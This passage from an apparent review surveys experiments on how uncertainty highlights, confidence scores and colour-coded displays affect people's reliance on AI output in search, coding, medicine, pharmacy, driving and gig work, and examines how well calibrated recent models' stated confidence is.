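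The gain came mainly from follow-up queries, which people made selectively. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at participants who had asked for the full comparison in their first query. With plain text, 2 out of 19 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second comparison, where the answer was right, and 2 out of 19 on the third, where it was wrong. With colour, the figures were 5 out of 24 and 15 out of 31. The red marks therefore prompted many more checks when the answer was wrong, although about half of the participants who saw them there still didn't follow up.

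Adding green made little apparent difference. The two coloured displays differed by five points, but with about 40 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is roughly 22 points either way, so green could have helped or harmed considerably. In pilot tests, schemes with one or two colours worked better than those with more.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) notes that designers usually expect marks of high confidence to raise trust and marks of low confidence to reduce it. In the car comparison, neither coloured display changed the reliability ratings significantly, though the lower rating for red alone came close (p = 0.06). The ratings alone would not have revealed the large change in people's decisions. People who saw colours were also more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources, perhaps because the marks made them think about accuracy.

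The researchers made the red marks unusually dependable by secretly supplying GPT-3 with the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third comparison. As a result, red usually appeared where the answer was wrong, and asking again produced the right figure. An ordinary language model can assign a high probability to a wrong figure, or repeat its mistake when asked again. The experiment shows that many people will act on a good warning when checking is easy, but it doesn't show that generation probabilities provide good warnings.

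### Highlights on advice that people could not check

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested highlights on participants who had no such easy check. They recruited 400 people online to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. They couldn't ask the model questions, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

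One group saw plain advice. Another saw highlights, with strong red for tokens whose probability was below about 0.37 and pink for those between 0.37 and 0.61. A third group saw the plain advice followed by a sentence reminding them to verify it. The last group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time. When it differed from a participant's first answer, people followed it at these rates:

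| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| Highlights | 52% | 38% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

Highlights reduced overreliance by a statistically significant 18 percentage points. They also seem to have made people accept correct advice less often, although this 14-point drop was not significant (p = 0.1). The highlights thus made people more reluctant to follow advice in general, with no clear evidence that people became better at telling good advice from bad.

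If both estimates are accurate, the highlights would help only when the advice is fairly poor. Under the earlier formula, 0.18(1 − p) must exceed 0.14p, where p is the share of disagreements in which the advice is right, so p must be below about 0.56. The real limit is lower, because the formula is for yes/no tasks and these questions had five options. Participants were right on only 36% of the logic questions before they saw any advice, so many who rejected a wrong answer kept a wrong answer of their own. None of the displays changed accuracy significantly in the experiment.

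The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio between following right and wrong advice, from 1.17 to 1.62. The same sentence appeared under every answer, so it couldn't show which answers were wrong. If it helped, it probably did so by making people read more carefully. But the reminder had no such effect on the jar estimates, and Bo and colleagues made many comparisons, so one result with p = 0.04 is weak evidence that a standing reminder works better than highlights.

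In the jar task, people who saw highlights moved their estimates towards good advice about as often as people who saw plain advice, but they were less likely to adopt the suggested number in full (30% compared with 47%). A yes/no measure of reliance would miss this partial acceptance.

Highlights also made people think less of the advice. Highlighting was the only display that scored significantly below plain advice on all three final survey questions, which asked whether the advice was accurate, was helpful, and had made participants more confident. People also spent longer on highlighted advice. Yet their lower opinion of the advice did not help them tell when to doubt it. On the logic questions, they gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

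The highlights may have had little to do with whether the advice was wrong. The researchers manipulated which answer the model recommended to get a fixed mix of right and wrong advice, so the wrong advice did not necessarily contain more red. The colours also showed uncertainty about individual words, while a mistake in a logical argument often lies in how one sentence follows from another. Participants knew that red meant "uncertain", but not that the researchers had measured uncertainty token by token.

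### Words, reasoning steps and whole answers

Granularity, the size of the piece to which a mark applies, was the subject of the 2026 experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. They asked 192 people with no medical occupation to answer eight difficult yes/no questions about medicine with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on four of them. Participants could click on links in the answer or use a search panel beside it. There were 48 people in each of four groups:

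- no marks of uncertainty
- red shading behind individual words
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a percentage for the main claim and for each argument for or against it
- one bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer

The planned analysis gave these averages:

| | No marks | Words | Steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI system | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
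| Confidence in the AI system's answer, from 1 to 5 | 3.58 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 3.50 |
| Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI system more often, although designers usually add such marks to encourage caution. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the system was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. Accuracy did not change significantly because half of the answers were wrong, so people accepted roughly as many extra wrong answers as extra right ones.

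The same shift could help people who use a more accurate system. If 80% of the answers had been right, a rise in agreement of 5.9 points on right answers and 5.6 on wrong ones would have increased accuracy by 0.8 × 5.9 − 0.2 × 5.6, or about 3.6 points. A table in the same paper gives a larger rise for wrong answers, from 47% to 58%, which would reduce the gain to a little under three points. So the increase in agreement isn't necessarily harmful, even though it suggests that people became more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, without getting better at spotting mistakes. The evidence for the increase is also fairly weak, since it only just reached significance and was one of many comparisons.

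Marks on reasoning steps instead reduced checking. In the interaction logs, people clicked links on 31.8% of questions with the diagram and 55.7% without marks, and searched on 24.7% and 34.2%, respectively. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives click rates for the diagram of 11.8% when the AI system was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which can't average 31.8%. But people with the diagram were also more likely to say they had based their answer on the AI system (74.3% compared with 67.5%), which is consistent with less checking.

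People who saw the diagram didn't agree with the AI system more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. They may have examined the arguments in the diagram instead of looking for outside evidence. This could save time when the arguments are sound, but a language model can argue convincingly for a false claim, and only an outside source is likely to reveal the mistake. Of the 21 people who said they had verified nothing despite seeing uncertainty information, 12 had seen the diagram. Still, people with the diagram searched more often when the system was wrong than when it was right.

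The single bar lowered people's confidence in their own answers without significantly changing their agreement or how much they checked. None of the displays significantly changed confidence in the AI system's answers. A later, exploratory section of the paper contradicts this, reporting that confidence in the system's answers was highest with the diagram and lowest without marks. That section uses different averages for the same ratings, so the planned analysis is safer to rely on.

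Granularity may not have caused any of these differences, because the score and the form of the display changed along with it. The word shading used generation probabilities. The diagram used percentages that the model stated and the researchers then recalibrated, and it laid out the answer as a network of arguments. The bar used a single stated percentage. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. The experiment is therefore useful for choosing between these three displays, but not for deciding whether small or large marks are better. A cleaner test would take one kind of score, average it over words, sentences or whole answers, and show it as background colour each time.

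The difficulty of the questions may also have limited any benefit. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, yet got only half the answers right. Marking uncertain words can prompt readers to look for evidence, but it doesn't help them understand the medical articles they find.

### Whether unmarked text looks verified

Highlighting some words may lead people to assume that the others have been checked. Several programmers interviewed for *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* said they took a lack of highlights as a sign that the code was correct. One explained, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted."

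How reasonable this assumption is depends on how many mistakes the marks catch. Suppose an AI system writes 100 factual statements, 10 of which are wrong, and two displays mark about the same number of them:

| | Wrong statements marked | Right statements marked | Unmarked statements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate marks | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 1 of 82, or 1.2% |
| Poor marks | 3 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 7 of 79, or 8.9% |

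The accurate marks give a reader good reason to worry less about unmarked statements, but with the poor ones, an unmarked statement is almost as likely to be wrong as any statement was without marks. A reader can't tell the two displays apart by looking at them.

Even a perfect set of highlights would miss some mistakes, because software can't highlight missing words. The base 7 program failed in one special case that its code didn't handle and the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people who saw the edit-based highlight on the extra "0" fixed the "0" but submitted the program with this flaw. But so did three of the ten who saw probability-based highlights and two of the eleven who saw none. The researchers suggest that a note in the margin could warn that something may be missing there.

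Neither this exercise nor the token survival rates give clear evidence that highlights made the programmers check unhighlighted code less. The groups were small, though, and the earlier experiments with medical images give more reason for concern, since readers of mammograms missed many more unmarked cancers when AI marks were on the screen.

Colour can also make a wrong answer look better supported. The highlights in *HoT* link facts in an AI answer to the same facts in the question. In a time-limited experiment, they cut the average time people took to judge an answer from 62 to 47 seconds and helped them recognise right answers, but also made them more likely to accept wrong ones. Because the highlights marked the model's use of facts rather than its uncertainty, this is only indirect evidence about uncertainty marks. It suggests that people can mistake a link to a fact for proof that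 the reasoning is sound.

Another approach colours phrases according to an estimate of whether they are true. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) showed 104 people scenarios with several designs of this kind, some of which also linked parts of an answer to source documents. Participants liked colour-coded phrases best, found answers in this style easy to check, and trusted the model more than when the text had no colour.

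Readers want to know whether a statement is true, and a factuality score estimates this more directly than a generation probability does. Colouring every phrase also leaves no plain text for readers to misinterpret. But green suggests more strongly than plain text that a statement is true, so a false statement in green could mislead people more. The results from Do and colleagues concern preferences, trust and ease of checking, so they don't show whether people would accept fewer false statements.

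A designer could also remove doubtful passages instead of marking them. Warren and colleagues cite research in which removing incorrect information increased trust, and the programmers who worked with Codex preferred no suggestion at all to one full of highlights. But readers may take the shortened answer as complete, and they lose any correct passages that the software removed by mistake.

### Why the results differ

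Most of these highlights used generation probability, yet they doubled accuracy in the car comparison and brought no measurable benefit to programmers. The experiments differed in what the marks covered and in what people could do next:

| Source | Did the marks match the mistakes? | What people could do about a mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, low-probability tokens | rarely | edit the code and run tests | no measurable benefit |
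| The same study, likely edits | closely, thanks to earlier edits of the same code | edit the code and run tests | faster work than with low-probability marks; no significant gain in accuracy |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | usually, by design | ask again and get the right figure | accuracy about twice as high on the hard comparison |
| Bo and colleagues | not necessarily | think again | less acceptance of wrong advice, and perhaps of right advice; no significant gain in accuracy |
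| Villavicencio and colleagues, word shading | not necessarily | follow links or search, but on hard questions | more agreement; no significant gain in accuracy |

How well the highlights match actual mistakes probably explains much of the difference. The best evidence comes from the two displays of Codex's programs. The programmers, exercises and number of highlighted characters were nearly the same for both, but the highlighted tokens differed, and people changed their behaviour noticeably when the highlights fell on real errors.

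Generation probability may also suit some kinds of content better than others. The car tool coloured only measurements, which, unlike variable names, have few acceptable alternatives. A designer could therefore mark only uncertain names, dates and quantities, which would also keep the number of marks low. No experiment here compares such a display with one that marks every uncertain word in the same text, so the type of content is a plausible but unproven explanation for the car result.

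A good highlight has little value if people can't act on it. People comparing cars could get the right figure within seconds by typing another query, but people reading a highlighted logical argument could only reread it. Those who were already unsure of the answer had little basis for deciding whether the highlighted word was a mistake, which may be why they followed all advice less.

The results also depend on the share of wrong answers. The logic and medical experiments used wrong answers half the time, and the car experiment measured its gain on one question that the model usually got wrong. With a model that is right 95% of the time, people would see far more needless highlights for every useful one. To find out whether highlights help in ordinary use, researchers would need to test them at a realistic error rate and measure both the mistakes people catch and the time they spend checking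 correct answers.

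## Uncertainty displays in clinical, operational and driving tasks

Most participants in the experiments so far judged unfamiliar material and lost little when they were wrong. A pharmacist, a ward manager or a driver knows the work, often has to decide quickly, and can cause real harm by accepting a bad output. An uncertainty display could help them more, because they are better able to check a doubtful output, or less, because they may already know which cases are hard.

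### Pharmacists checking pills

Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, asked 30 licensed American pharmacists to check photographs of filled medicine bottles, as in the earlier eye-tracking study. An AI system recommended accepting or rejecting each bottle, and half of the pharmacists also saw a coloured histogram of its predictions. After each of 100 bottles, the pharmacists learned whether they had been right and rated their trust in the system on a slider. The system was right about 82 bottles, but it rejected 16 that were correctly filled and approved two that held the wrong drug.

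The evidence that the histogram raised pharmacists' trust in the system is weak. Pharmacists with the histogram trusted the system more at the end (d = 0.68), but the published p-value of .04 comes from a one-tailed test, which tests only for an increase. The usual two-tailed test would give about .07. Average trust over the whole session was 76.9 out of 100 with the histogram and 70.3 without it, which was not significant even with the one-tailed test (p = .16). Before they started, the groups also differed in their general readiness to trust machines by about 0.3 standard deviations, nearly as much as they later differed in average trust (0.38).

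With the histogram, trust rose more after the system correctly approved a bottle and fell more after it approved a wrong drug. Kim and colleagues suggest that approving a wrong drug looked especially bad because the histogram had shown high certainty, though this result is based on two bottles.

When the system correctly rejected a wrong drug, trust also fell among pharmacists who saw the histogram but rose among those who did not. For 16 of these 22 bottles, the histogram was spread out and multicoloured. It showed the model's uncertainty about which drug was in the bottle, but the pharmacist needed to know only whether it was the prescribed one. A model can give two drugs similar probabilities and still be right to reject the bottle if neither is on the prescription. Showing the probability that the bottle held the prescribed drug would have matched the decision better.

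One pharmacist reported slowing down whenever red and yellow appeared, as a designer would want. Kim and colleagues did not analyse accuracy or speed, so their results can't show whether changes in trust accompanied better decisions.

### Overlays on medical images

Before radiotherapy, a doctor outlines the area to treat and the organs to spare on a scan. Software can draw a first version for the doctor to correct. *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an uncertainty overlay changes these corrections. Four radiation oncologists with 7 to 18 years of experience corrected outlines of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same outlines again with a map colored from blue to red by how much ten versions of the model disagreed at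 each point. They could adjust the map's opacity to keep the tissue underneath visible.

Three of the four worked faster with the map. Their median times per patient fell from 4.5 to 3.8 minutes, from 7 to 6, and from 6 to 4. The fourth did not time the work and estimated 7 minutes in both rounds.

Rogowski and colleagues found the clearest change in areas of low uncertainty, where the doctors made half as many edits to the prostate outline. They had expected the doctors to concentrate on the most uncertain areas. The doctors seem to have taken blue to mean that an area needed no further checking, much as some programmers took unhighlighted code to be correct.

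This was an improvement only if the edits the doctors skipped were unnecessary. Many may have been, because the model's outlines were already very close to what the doctors wanted, with overlap scores of 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1. But the researchers compared the doctors' outlines only with the model's and with each other, not with an independent correct outline, so they can't tell whether the doctors saved effort or missed errors. The doctors also always used the map second, after they had already done the task once, so practice or boredom could explain some of the difference. If they had simply become less thorough, though, one would expect fewer edits to the rectum outline, and there was no clear drop.

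The doctors' statements again differed from their behavior. As a group, they were slightly less confident in their final prostate outlines when they had the uncertainty map, yet they changed the model's outlines less. The ratings of the doctor who found the map unhelpful changed the most.

Specialists can accept a model's mistakes even when they see an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. The scores may still have helped, but the study had no comparison group without them. The researchers also chose some mistakes with low uncertainty scores, which gave experts who trusted the scores a reason to agree.

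A continuous colour scale may show doctors more than they need. Rogowski and colleagues cite a study in which radiation oncologists and therapists preferred a map with only two levels. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues, 2026) compared raw numbers with a two-level warning, but tested them on an AI system rather than doctors. For 500 chest X-rays, this system received an image model's findings and either accepted them or asked for a further check, such as a second reading by a radiologist. Among findings the image model was less certain about, confident misdiagnoses fell from 8.5% with raw numbers to 2.7% with the warning.

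Much of the fall came from extra caution, since the system sent 84% of these findings for a check with the flag, compared with 66% with raw numbers. If the misdiagnosis figures are shares of all such findings, about 25% of the diagnoses it made without a check were wrong with raw numbers and about 17% with the flag, so it also became somewhat more selective. The flag had an advantage over the numbers because the researchers had set its threshold using cases with known answers. People may respond differently. Hauke and colleagues cite a review which concluded that the benefits of uncertainty estimates for clinicians remain largely uninvestigated.

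### Forecasts for ward managers

Rollwagen and colleagues, whose eye-tracking comparison of explanations appeared earlier, also showed their 16 participants (12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses) forecasts of care demand and staff absences for the next 30 days. People planning hospital shifts can't check such forecasts against a scan or photograph. Each participant used three versions: a plain line, a line inside a band that was wider on uncertain days, and a line and band with a record of past forecasts. A note explained how to read the band.

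| | Line | Line and band | Line, band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own decisions, from 1 to 7 | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| Score on questions about the forecast, from 0 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Score on finding the least uncertain days for care demand | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Score on finding the most uncertain days for absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Scores rise when people name the right days and fall when they name wrong ones. The second row shows the average score across three questions, such as which days needed a change of plan.

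The display had a significant effect on confidence (p = .011), mainly because managers were less confident with the band than with the plain line. They answered questions about the forecast roughly equally well with all three versions. Their confidence had no significant link to their scores (p = .232), so it was a poor guide to whether the display had helped.

Confidence probably dropped more because of confusion than sensible caution, since many participants couldn't read the band. When asked to pick the most uncertain day, they often chose the day when the band was highest instead of widest. This mistake matters in practice because a high, narrow band means that the ward will almost certainly be busy, while a lower, wide one means that the planner should prepare for several possibilities.

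The managers' staffing experience hadn't prepared them for this kind of chart. Even some who broadly understood it didn't know how to use it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another's answer was to schedule spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. A designer could put that advice beside the band.

The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, so the results don't show how planners would respond to a real model's errors over several months. The version with past forecasts always came after the version with the band alone, so practice may explain some of its better scores.

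### Recommendations for uncrewed vehicles

In research on automation, "transparency" usually means openness about how a system reached its advice, not see-through marks. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, compared this openness with statements of confidence. For each of 200 missions, 131 students had 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and risk of detection. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

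In half of the missions, the adviser showed only how much weight it gave to each criterion. In the other half, it also showed how it had calculated each vehicle's scores, so a student could notice that the calculation left out rain on the route. About half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these words meant 90% and 60%, and the adviser was right at exactly those rates.

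| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Sensitivity (d′) | Missions right, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | 81.8% |
| Weights and calculations | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | 86.5% |
| Weights only, with confidence | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | 83.3% |
| Weights and calculations, with confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | 86.5% |

The last column applies the earlier formula for team accuracy to the published rates. Seeing the calculations made people more accurate, sped up their correct decisions, reduced their workload and raised their trust. It also made them more willing to accept advice in general, but didn't help them reject more of the wrong advice. Confidence information had no significant overall effect on any of these measures.

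Participants used the confidence information. When the adviser was highly rather than somewhat confident, they accepted more of its correct advice (91% vs. 87%) but rejected less of its incorrect advice (64% vs. 74%). They became more willing to accept advice (a shift in criterion), but their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice (sensitivity) did not change significantly.

They also had little to gain, since the published rates imply that they chose correctly on about 88% of the highly confident missions, and accepting every recommendation would have given 90%. On the somewhat confident missions, they were right about 82% of the time, the same as when they practised without advice. Conditions otherwise favoured the display, because the researchers assigned confidence levels to missions at random. Low confidence therefore didn't mean that a case was harder for people, unlike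 in the income-prediction experiment.

Confidence displays helped pilots in an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), which Tatasciore and colleagues summarise. The pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Those who saw the system's confidence in each case were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. A common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

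The two experiments differed in how often low-confidence advice was right. The pilots' system was right in 89% of cases when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low. With two options, someone who always rejects advice that is right 25% of the time will be right 75% of the time, without judging individual cases. Someone who rejects every "somewhat confident" recommendation about vehicles will be right only 40% of the time. A warning is therefore easy to use when the advice is more likely wrong than right, but when the advice is still probably right, it helps only people who can find the mistakes themselves.

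### Customer emails and identity checks

Whether a system shows uncertainty as a number or a colour can change which mistakes people catch. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people, about half of them students, to answer customer emails by choosing from eight prepared replies. A simulated AI system ranked the replies and marked them with traffic lights for one group and decimals for the other. For two of the ten emails, the system ranked the best reply second.

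| Scores of the two top replies | Traffic lights | Right with traffic lights | Right with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow, red | 84% | 96% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | yellow, yellow | 88% | 66% |

In the first case, the right reply had a red light, which may have warned people away from it. In the second, the lights were equal, so people had to decide for themselves, while the decimals favoured the wrong reply. The thresholds between colours may have mattered more than whether the display used colours or numbers, but two emails are too few to establish this. Markus and colleagues also couldn't explain why the groups differed on one email that the system had ranked correctly. Ratings of mental effort and other demands did not differ significantly between the groups.

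Officers who compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph also use software that produces a score. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested such a score with 75 people recruited online. An AI system judged each of 160 pairs of faces a "match" or "mismatch", and for half of the pairs it also gave a similarity percentage. The percentage raised participants' accuracy by 1.1 points overall, but it helped only when the AI system was right.

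People can easily mistake a similarity percentage for confidence. In the study by Kokje and colleagues, the model classified a pair as a match at about 60% similarity or more, so 25% was a clear mismatch and 58% was a close call. Someone who didn't know the threshold might read 58% as weak evidence for a match. Kokje and colleagues found that the percentages made people follow the system more in general. Border officers may use them differently, particularly because mismatches are rare at a border but make up half of the pairs in many experiments.

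### Automated cars

A person in an automated car may have only seconds to respond. *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) reports a simulator study in which 59 Swedish drivers travelled through snow, some with a continuous display of the car's ability to drive itself and some without it.

Drivers with the display took control faster when they needed to, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less. This combination makes sense if they didn't trust the car at all times but used the display to decide when they could safely look away, expecting it to warn them before the car got into difficulty. The same habit would be dangerous if the display kept showing high ability until the car failed.

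*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) used a stylised heartbeat and a number to show a simulated car's uncertainty while drivers worked on a visual search task. Drivers adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed and took control more safely in critical situations. But the display increased their workload and interfered with the search task. The heartbeat and the search task were both visual, so a sound or vibration might have interfered less.

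These results are more encouraging than many of the results for written answers or recommendations. Drivers can use an automated car's uncertainty display to judge when to start watching the road, and when they look up they can often see the problem directly, without having to work out whether a particular output is right. However, drivers in a simulator can't be hurt, and a single session gives them little time to habituate to the display.

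### Earnings ranges for gig drivers

Gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food through apps, bear the cost themselves when a forecast is wrong. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers in four American cities a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. The drivers used it for seven working days over about two weeks. The estimates were averages of other drivers' past earnings. One version showed the average for the week and another the average for each day. A third added a range from a bad week to a good one. A fourth showed the same range but worded the estimate more cautiously, as what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

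| Version | Trust before use | Trust during use | Trust at the end | Continued reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.59 | 0.32 |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 3.27 | 0.60 |
| Range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Range with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 0.59 |

Trust is on a scale from 1 to 5. The last three columns are statistical estimates that adjust for how closely the tool's figures had matched drivers' earnings.

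Before trying it, drivers who saw the plain range trusted the tool significantly more than those who saw only a weekly average. By the end of the study, trust did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

Drivers relied on the tool significantly more when it showed daily averages or the cautiously worded range than when it showed the weekly average. Reliance with the plain range was not significantly higher than with the weekly average. The cautious range had the lowest trust during use but nearly the highest reliance. Chen and colleagues suggest that its wording gave drivers more realistic expectations, so they were less likely to give up on the tool.

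That explanation is plausible, but the measure of reliance was broad. A driver counted as relying on the tool only if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey. A driver who was too busy for the survey therefore counted as having stopped relying on the tool, while a driver who completed it might have ignored the recommended hours. Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished, and each version started with only about a dozen.

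Three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges paid particular attention to the optimistic end. One lost trust largely because the pessimistic figure seemed implausibly low, even though it came from other drivers' actual earnings. He judged the range as a prediction about himself, but it described variation between drivers and weeks.

### Time, checking and expertise

The settings differ in how much a person can do about a warning:

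| Setting | Time available | How the person can check | Ability to judge unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | up to an hour for 100 bottles | compare two photographs | high |
| Radiation oncologists | several minutes per patient | inspect the scan and redraw the outline | high |
| Shift planners | usually weeks before the shift | use local knowledge, then wait | partial |
| Vehicle operators | 25 seconds per mission | recalculate the scores | high after training |
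| Drivers of automated cars | seconds | look at the road | high, once they are watching |
| Gig drivers | hours or days | work the shift | partial, from experience |

Checking was easiest for people in the automated car and for the pharmacists, who had the evidence in view. It was hardest for gig drivers, who could test an estimate only by giving up hours they might have used differently. Shift planners and gig drivers could still respond to uncertainty without checking the forecast, for example by arranging spare staff or not counting on the predicted earnings. A display that suggests a precaution may therefore be more useful to them than one that prompts a check.

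Time pressure could make confidence displays more valuable. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which alarms with several levels, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", worked better than alarms with two. People in those experiments also had a second task, so the levels may have helped them decide when to interrupt it. The students choosing vehicles had only one task and usually took about 11 of the 25 seconds available, which left them time to examine every recommendation. This explanation also fits the driving results, but none of these experiments varied time pressure while keeping the display and the task the same.

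The experienced auditors described earlier used a margin of error more appropriately when the chart showed it, while the ward managers misread a similar display. This difference may come from the auditors' familiarity with judging figures against ranges rather than from their years of work. Some planners thought the forecast view would be most useful to new colleagues, and one said it offered little to an experienced planner.

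AI help can also weaken people's sense of when they are right. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, dental students, general dentists and dental radiologists assessed early tooth decay with and without AI support. Without it, all three groups were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Their confidence rose in both cases when they had AI support, and the gap narrowed for the students and general dentists but stayed clearer for the radiologists. People use their own confidence to help decide whether to override a system, so less specialised users may need more help from the display when AI support makes that confidence a poorer guide. The radiologists' clearer gap doesn't mean that the AI support was safe for them, as the study's subtitle refers to "potential risks for experts".

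## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong

A visual encoding reproduces any error in the confidence score it displays. If a model reports a confidence of 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time, a well-designed display only makes the wrong number clearer. It may also make people more likely to act on that number, as the frequency format may have done in Cao and colleagues' skin-cancer experiment.

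### When an output is worth checking

Let p be the chance that an output is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong output, and c the cost of checking. If a check always finds and fixes a mistake, it is worthwhile when

(1 − p)·L > c.

With L = 10 and c = 2, people should check outputs whose chance of being right is below 0.8. Someone who follows this rule but sees the wrong p will sometimes make the wrong choice:

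| Displayed p | True p | What the person does | What a check would save, on average | Loss from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | skips the check | 3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | checks | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | skips the check | 1.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | checks | 2.5 | none |

In the first row, the person skips a check worth 3 to save 2. In the second, they spend 2 on a check worth 1. The other two displays are also wrong by 10 or 15 points, but they do no harm because the displayed and true values are on the same side of 0.8. If the person had more to lose, with L at 20, the threshold would be 0.9 and the third display would lead them to skip a check they needed.

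Overconfidence can lead to larger losses than underconfidence. A needless check wastes at most 2 here, but skipping a check on an output that is almost certainly wrong loses nearly 8. The rule also assumes that checks find every mistake. If they find only half, checking is worthwhile only when p is below 0.6.

### How well calibrated recent models are

Some recent models state their confidence fairly accurately, and others do so very badly. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

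Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were near 25% or between 80% and 100%. If a product switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to this cheaper model, its display could stay the same while its percentages became far less reliable.

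The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A model that was always right but always stated 70% would score 0.09 and beat all 15 models, despite being underconfident by 30 points. The benchmark also compares average confidence with accuracy, and by that measure Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question. The questions were unusual, and a quarter of them asked for facts the models could not have known, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

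Models can still be very overconfident about hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its probabilities were much too high, but it tended to give higher ones to the conjectures it went on to resolve. Recalibration could lower such probabilities while preserving their useful ranking. Part of the overconfidence may come from choosing problems by the model's own estimates, which favours problems where it overestimated its chances.

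### Mistakes that a model repeats

A score based on agreement among repeated answers can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, whatever colour or threshold the designer chooses.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the phrase-by-phrase scores in *SPANUQ*, measured how often this happens. Five independent annotators checked 2,000 phrases from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, against outside sources. The researchers compared these judgements with the share of repeated answers that contradicted each phrase, leaving out answers that didn't mention it. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

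| Repeated answers that contradicted the phrase | Phrases | Share that were wrong | Number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 20% | 1,562 | 5.8% | 91 |
| 20% to 40% | 122 | 36.1% | 44 |
| 40% to 60% | 66 | 47.0% | 31 |
| 60% to 80% | 81 | 72.8% | 59 |
| 80% or more | 169 | 87.6% | 148 |

The score is informative because the share of wrong phrases rises from each band to the next. But about a quarter of the 373 wrong phrases are in the lowest band, and a display that marked phrases contradicted by at least half of the repeated answers would miss about 39% of the wrong phrases.

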